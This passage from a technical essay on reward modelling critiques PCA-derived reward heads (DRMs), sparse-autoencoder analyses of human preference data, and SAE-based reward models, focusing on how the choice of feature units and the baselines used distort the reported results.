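Only the last combination was more accurate than the untrained model. Without the condition, GDPO scored 2.9 percentage points higher than GRPO on this test, and the two differed by less than one point on four other mathematics tests. The evidence from training models to use external tools is stronger, because those results are averaged over five runs. GDPO raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, reduced correct formatting to zero.

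Others disagree about how widely to use the method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it essential when rewards have very different scales. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports four attempts with variants of GDPO, none of which beat a simpler baseline, and warns that normalising every reward dilutes the signal for correctness. One attempt was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the four are weak evidence against the formula itself. But the resulting recommendation, to give secondary rewards only when the answer is correct, agrees with what Liu and colleagues found.

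A more radical option is to discard the size of rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes GOPO, which ranks the answers in each group and trains on the ranks, so any change to the scores that preserves their order, even a nonlinear one, leaves the result the same. The guide argues that reward models learn from comparisons, so only their rankings are trustworthy. This claim is too strong if the Bradley-Terry model holds, because the size of the gap between two scores then measures how consistently raters prefer one answer. If the model doesn't hold, ranks are safer, but they don't distinguish a preference shared by 51% of raters from one shared by 99%.

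## Finding features in reward models and preference data

The search for feedback features in preference data also depends on units. Suppose that in a dataset, the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses has a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the difference in politeness has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the correlation between these differences is −0.2.

If an analyst measures length in tokens, the variance of length is 10,000 and that of politeness is 0.09, so the first principal component is length and accounts for over 99.9% of the variance. In thousands of tokens, the variance of length is 0.01, and the first component is politeness, which accounts for about 90%. Standardising both features removes the dependence on units, but the first component then contrasts short, polite responses with long, impolite ones and accounts for 60% of the variance. The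 analyst can't tell from any of these results what raters want, because PCA finds the largest differences between responses and raters may care about small ones.

### Principal components as reward heads

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, nevertheless built reward models from such components. An ordinary reward model has one readout vector, or head. Their Decomposed Reward Models (DRMs) have many heads, and finding them requires no training:

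1. Run about 550,000 pairs of responses through a language model or an existing reward model.
2. For each pair, subtract the activation of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. Call the difference z.
3. Apply PCA to these differences and use each component w as a reward head with the score w·h.

The sign of a principal component w is arbitrary, so the method also uses −w as a head. Most experiments used 50 components and their negatives. A new user then supplies a few comparisons, and the method gives more weight to the heads that predict them better.

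Luo and colleagues ran PCA with a standard software library's default settings, which subtract the mean but do not rescale the coordinates. The reward head's input is usually the activation after the gains of the last normalisation. Each coordinate of that activation can be multiplied by its own factor without changing the reward, as long as the head's weights are divided by the same factors. PCA's result depends on those factors, so two reward models that give every response the same score could produce different DRM heads.

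### The derivation

To justify the use of PCA, Luo and colleagues start from the usual training objective. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of the rater's choice is σ(w·z), where σ is the logistic function, so training maximises

E[log σ(w·z)] − λ‖w‖²

At the maximum, the gradient E[(1 − σ(w·z)) z] − 2λw is zero. For small scores, they approximate 1 − σ(x) by ½ + cx with a constant c. They also assume that z has a mean of zero, which removes the term with ½ and leaves

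cΣw = 2λw

This looks like the eigenvector equation of PCA. They describe the connection as approximate, but it has more serious problems than that.

As with a probe, the penalty on w makes the result depend on units, so even a correct derivation from this objective would give a different head if length were measured in thousands of tokens instead of tokens.

Centring also removes the preference, because it subtracts the mean of z, m, which is the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. Without m, the gradient at w = 0 is zero, and because the objective is concave, w = 0 is exactly optimal. The labels hardly affect the components either. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a pair turns z into −z but leaves zzᵀ unchanged, so the labels affect the covariance matrix only through the mmᵀ that PCA subtracts. If every rater had made the opposite choice, mmᵀ would be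 the same, and so would all the components.

Finally, the constant c is −1/4, because 1 − σ(x) falls as x grows. The equation is therefore

Σw = −8λw

and a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is again w = 0. Luo and colleagues also consider fixing the length of w at one instead of penalising it. For small scores and centred data, the objective is then about −log 2 − wᵀΣw/8, which is largest in the direction of least variance. That is the last principal component, not the first.

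Keeping the mean gives a useful answer. If S is the average of zzᵀ, the same approximation leads to

w = 2(S + 8λI)⁻¹m

With a very strong penalty, this points along the average difference m. With no penalty, it points along S⁻¹m, which has the same direction as Σ⁻¹m.

### Why the heads work anyway

The experiments gave good results and don't depend on the derivation. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better response, the first component of the reward model Gemma-2B-RM was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a head that Luo and colleagues trained on the same preference data. With a larger reward model based on Llama-3-8B, the first component scored slightly higher than the trained head on RewardBench and slightly lower on RPR, a test of preferences that depend on context.

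They take this as evidence that PCA approximates preference learning. A simpler explanation is that both networks were already reward models. Both had been trained so that a single head could compute a score from their activations, and this training may well have spread the activations further apart along the direction that separates good responses from bad ones. PCA would then recover a preference that the networks had already learned.

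Other components did well on particular attributes. One of Gemma's components scored 96.4% on humour, compared with 69.0% for the trained head, and the best component for user-friendliness scored 79.8%, compared with 50.6%. Each was the best of about a hundred heads, chosen on the same 80 or so examples used to score it, which inflates the scores. But if a hundred heads guessed at random, the best would get about 64% on such a test, so selection alone can't explain the 96.4%.

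The next table shows accuracy after adapting to 15 comparisons for each RewardBench category or 5 for each RPR category. Where there were two kinds of random heads, their column gives the better result.

| Model and test | One trained head | Random heads, adapted | DRM heads, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-RM, RewardBench | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Gemma-2B-RM, RPR | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
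| Llama3-8B-RM, RewardBench | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Llama3-8B-RM, RPR | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, RewardBench | 75.9% | 77.0% | 83.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, RPR | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |

DRM heads beat random heads in every row, so the components contain something useful. But for Gemma-2B-RM, random heads achieve about two thirds of the gain on RewardBench and a larger share on RPR. The trained head is a weak baseline because it had no adaptation examples. The last two rows are the best evidence for the method, because Gemma-2-9B-it is an ordinary chat model. Luo and colleagues say that DRMs beat the trained head by 7.8% and 26% in these rows, but those figures match the gains over random heads. The gains over the trained head are 9% and 7%.

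The adaptation formula helps to explain why random heads do so well. Each head gets a weight proportional to e^(−loss), and the loss of −w exceeds that of w by exactly the average of w·z over the user's examples. A component therefore outweighs its negative by a factor of

e^(average of w·z)

When scores are small, the combined head is roughly the user's average difference m, restricted to the 50 components, so adaptation restores the mean that PCA removed. Random directions can also approximate m, but with more noise.

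Luo and colleagues normalise the activations during adaptation so that examples with large values don't dominate the loss. Repeating the PCA on rescaled coordinates would show how much the heads themselves depend on the original scale.

### Methods that give the same head in any units

Logistic regression without a penalty chooses w to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. That probability depends on the data only through w·z, so if rescaling changes z to Dz, the best w becomes D⁻¹w and every prediction stays the same. The average difference multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹m, changes in the same way, since m becomes Dm and Σ becomes DΣD. If the differences follow a normal distribution, both methods give the same direction.

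Suppose that chosen responses in the invented dataset are on average 20 tokens longer and 0.15 points more polite than rejected ones. If these differences are normally distributed, each head gives the chosen response the higher score in the following share of pairs.

| Head | Length in tokens | Length in thousands of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 58% | 69% |
| Average difference m | 58% | 70% |
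| First component of standardised features | 58% | 58% |
| Σ⁻¹m or unpenalised logistic regression | 72% | 72% |

The third row shows that a method can be independent of units and still perform badly. Correlation PCA gives the same head in both columns, but it doesn't use the raters' choices.

The logistic regression weights are 0.00625 per token and 3.75 per point of politeness, so raters value one more point of politeness as much as 600 more tokens. The ratio here comes from the data rather than from the analyst's choice of units.

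Like whitening, both methods need many more pairs than coordinates. With too few pairs, some w can usually reproduce every choice, and the logistic weights then grow without limit. The 550,000 pairs in the DRM experiments would be ample for Gemma-2B's 2,048 coordinates, so fitting this regression until it converges would take little compute and give a stronger baseline than a head trained for one pass through the data.

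### Comparing two reward heads

Reward heads are readout vectors, so the distances and cosines between them depend on the units of the features. This includes the distance between preference vectors, which Luo and colleagues call a natural way to compare preferences. Suppose head A adds 0.01 to the reward per token and 1 per point of politeness, while head B subtracts 0.01 per token and adds 1 per point of politeness. If length is measured in tokens, the cosine between their weights is 0.9998. If length is measured in thousands of tokens, the weights become (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and the cosine is −0.98.

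For any two readout vectors, the unit-free counterpart of the cosine is the correlation between their scores. For heads A and B, this correlation is −0.84 in both units. If score differences are normally distributed around zero, two heads with correlation ρ prefer the same response in a fraction 1 − arccos(ρ)/π of pairs. Heads A and B agree on about 18% of pairs.

The correlation between two heads should use the differences in their scores between responses to the same prompt. Otherwise, the heads could correlate because both score some prompts higher than others. EPIC removes shaping before correlating rewards for the same reason. The correlation still depends on which pairs of responses are used, since two heads may score responses similarly on everyday questions but differently on dangerous ones. It therefore makes sense to compute it separately for each kind of prompt.

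The same issue affects a map of human preferences in the DRM paper. For each attribute, Luo and colleagues list the weights that adaptation gives to the heads, then correlate these lists. Storytelling and humour have a correlation of about 0.87, while scientific rigour and chat have −0.46, which they interpret as a possible conflict. But correlating the weights counts every component equally, whatever its variance. For example, if two components have variances of 100 and 1, two heads with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a weight cosine of −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of +0.83 because both heads give the first component the same weight. Scientific rigour and chat may therefore conflict less than their weights suggest.

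### What's in My Human Feedback?

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features in the preference data rather than in a reward model. They embedded each response with a general text-embedding model and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired responses. Its dictionary has only 32 entries, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of it than response B, and negative when it has less.

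A language model then described each feature in words, based on five pairs with large values. To check a description, another language model read 300 other pairs and judged which response fitted it better. Movva and colleagues kept a feature only if these judgements correlated significantly with its values. Finally, they estimated its effect on the raters' choices with a logistic regression,

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

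where z is the feature and ℓ is the difference in word count.

They applied this to seven datasets and measured prediction by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The sparse features averaged 0.672, and a fine-tuned reward model averaged 0.766. So 32 features provide roughly two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share ranges from 30% on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, to 93% on LMArena, where members of the public vote on chatbot answers. In one dataset, raters also wrote down their reasons. An active feature matched the stated reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

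Each effect below is the difference in predicted win rate, in percentage points, between pairs where the feature favours one response and pairs where it favours the other.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
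| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement, not practical guidance | +10 | 18% |

The examples suggest that raters in Community Alignment disliked hearing about sustainability when they had asked for something else, such as an outfit for a formal event. They probably don't object to the topic as such, since most describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model trained on these data could still learn to penalise the topic where it is relevant.

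Movva and colleagues used the LMArena result to improve a reward model's safety. The refusal feature was strongest in pairs where one response refused a toxic request and the other complied, and voters mostly chose the one that complied. The researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the largest feature values and trained a reward model on the modified dataset. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing gives 25%, while its accuracy elsewhere hardly changed. This is a large improvement from relabelling a small part of the data, but it doesn't make the model safe, since established reward models score above 80% on that part of the benchmark.

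### How the features are scaled

Movva and colleagues report each feature's effect as a regression coefficient β and as a change in win rate. Multiplying a finished feature by a positive constant changes neither. They divide each feature by its standard deviation before the regression, so β is the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase. Such an increase multiplies the odds by e^β, not the log-odds as they write. The change in win rate depends only on the feature's sign, which stays the same when the feature is multiplied by a positive constant. The unit of length doesn't matter either, because the regression has no penalty and γ adjusts to the unit.

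These two effect sizes can rank features differently. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of lists lowers the win rate by 48 points, and giving direct, practical answers raises it by 36. But per standard deviation, averaged across raters, the effects are −0.37 and 0.39, so the second is slightly larger in magnitude. One reason is that the standard deviation of a sparse feature depends on how often it occurs. If a feature only takes the values −1, 0 and 1, its standard deviation is the square root of the share of pairs that have it. On that assumption, refusals and formatting in LMArena both have an effect of about 0.26 in magnitude per standard deviation, although they change the win rate by −31 and +19 points.

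The change in win rate better measures how raters react when a feature is present, while the effect per standard deviation better measures how much the feature matters across a dataset. Both depend on how developers generated the responses. If all responses were nearly the same length, length would have a small effect by either measure, even if raters cared strongly about it.

The win rate has a clear advantage for comparing datasets, because one standard deviation of a feature is a different amount in each dataset. Movva and colleagues had a language model mark which response showed a given feature more, using the same description of the feature for every dataset. They found that flippant jokes raise the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it on HH-RLHF.

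A standardised effect can also describe disagreement between raters. The average effect of using paragraphs instead of lists is −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across raters. Their ratio doesn't depend on the feature's scale, and it implies that nearly a fifth of raters prefer paragraphs.

A sparse autoencoder's training depends on the scale of the embeddings, and standardising the features afterwards doesn't remove that dependence. Movva and colleagues found similar features on HH-RLHF when they used a different embedding model, which changes far more than the units. That is reassuring, but they show examples of matched pairs and give no overall rate of agreement.

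They also replaced the autoencoder with PCA on the same differences. On average, only 4.9 of 32 principal components had a description that passed the check, compared with 19.6 of 32 autoencoder features and 12.7 of the 32 raw coordinates with the most variance. The check probably favours the autoencoder, since it uses only pairs in which the feature being checked isn't zero. Autoencoder features are zero for most pairs, but principal components almost never are, so the check on a component includes many pairs that barely differ in that component. Even so, 4.9 is low enough to suggest caution about giving DRM heads names such as "humour" based on a good score on one test.

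### Sparse autoencoders inside reward models

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built an autoencoder into the reward model itself. Their model, SARM, takes the activation from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, encodes it as sparse features z₁, z₂, … and computes

reward = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Each score is a sum of contributions from a limited number of features. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, ahead of the other models compared, including GPT-4.1 at 72.3. With a randomly initialised encoder, the score fell to 68.4, so the pretrained features help.

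Zhang and colleagues show what a feature does by quoting its weight, such as +0.00080 for calculations and programming and −0.00088 for harmful advice. The signs are meaningful, but the sizes depend on each feature's scale. Pretraining fixes that scale through the usual constraint that decoder vectors have length one.

The reward model doesn't use the decoder, so the decoder no longer fixes the scale of the features. Training also changes the layers below the frozen encoder, so the typical size of each feature can drift. The four quoted weights differ by at most 24%, and a modest difference in typical activation could reverse their order. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its feature would give a fairer ranking. To rank features by how much they separate good responses from bad ones, one could multiply each weight by the average difference in the feature between chosen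 and rejected responses. These products add up to the average difference in reward.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the model's preferences by multiplying the weight of one safety feature by a constant, which raised the rewards of safe responses and left most other rewards unchanged. Multiplying the weight has the same effect on the reward whatever units the feature's activation is measured in, but adding a constant to the weight would not. They chose the feature by comparing its activations on chosen and rejected responses. A difference in average activation grows with the feature's scale, unlike a difference in how often the feature is active.

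*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), designed for small preference datasets, ranks dictionary entries by the share of preferred responses in which each is active minus the share of rejected responses in which it is active. Rescaling an entry by a positive factor does not change whether it is active, so the ranking does not depend on the entries' scale. The method then selects the 128 entries with the largest differences in each direction, computes the dot product of the activation with each of their decoder vectors, and trains a small network on the resulting 256 numbers.

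The ranking improves accuracy only slightly. With Gemma-2-9B-it, the selected directions reached 94.4% accuracy on the safety dataset SafeRLHF, while random directions reached 93.0%. The differences on the other two datasets were 2.2 and 2.9 percentage points. As with the DRM heads, a trained final step can extract much of the preference from almost any reasonable set of directions, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a method has found the features raters care about.

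Liu and colleagues also compared SparseRM with a reward head trained on the full activation. The full activation was equally accurate or slightly better on the original data, but selecting a language model's training data with SparseRM gave results 0.3 to 1.2 points better. They attribute this to a smaller shift between the original and newly generated responses, because the average cosine between the two sets was higher in SparseRM's 256 dimensions than in the full space. Cosines from different coordinate systems don't support that conclusion. If the 256 directions share a large component that hardly varies, all the cosines rise, whether or not the responses have shifted. Dividing the shift in each head's average score by that score's standard deviation would put both shifts in the same unit, so they could be compared directly.
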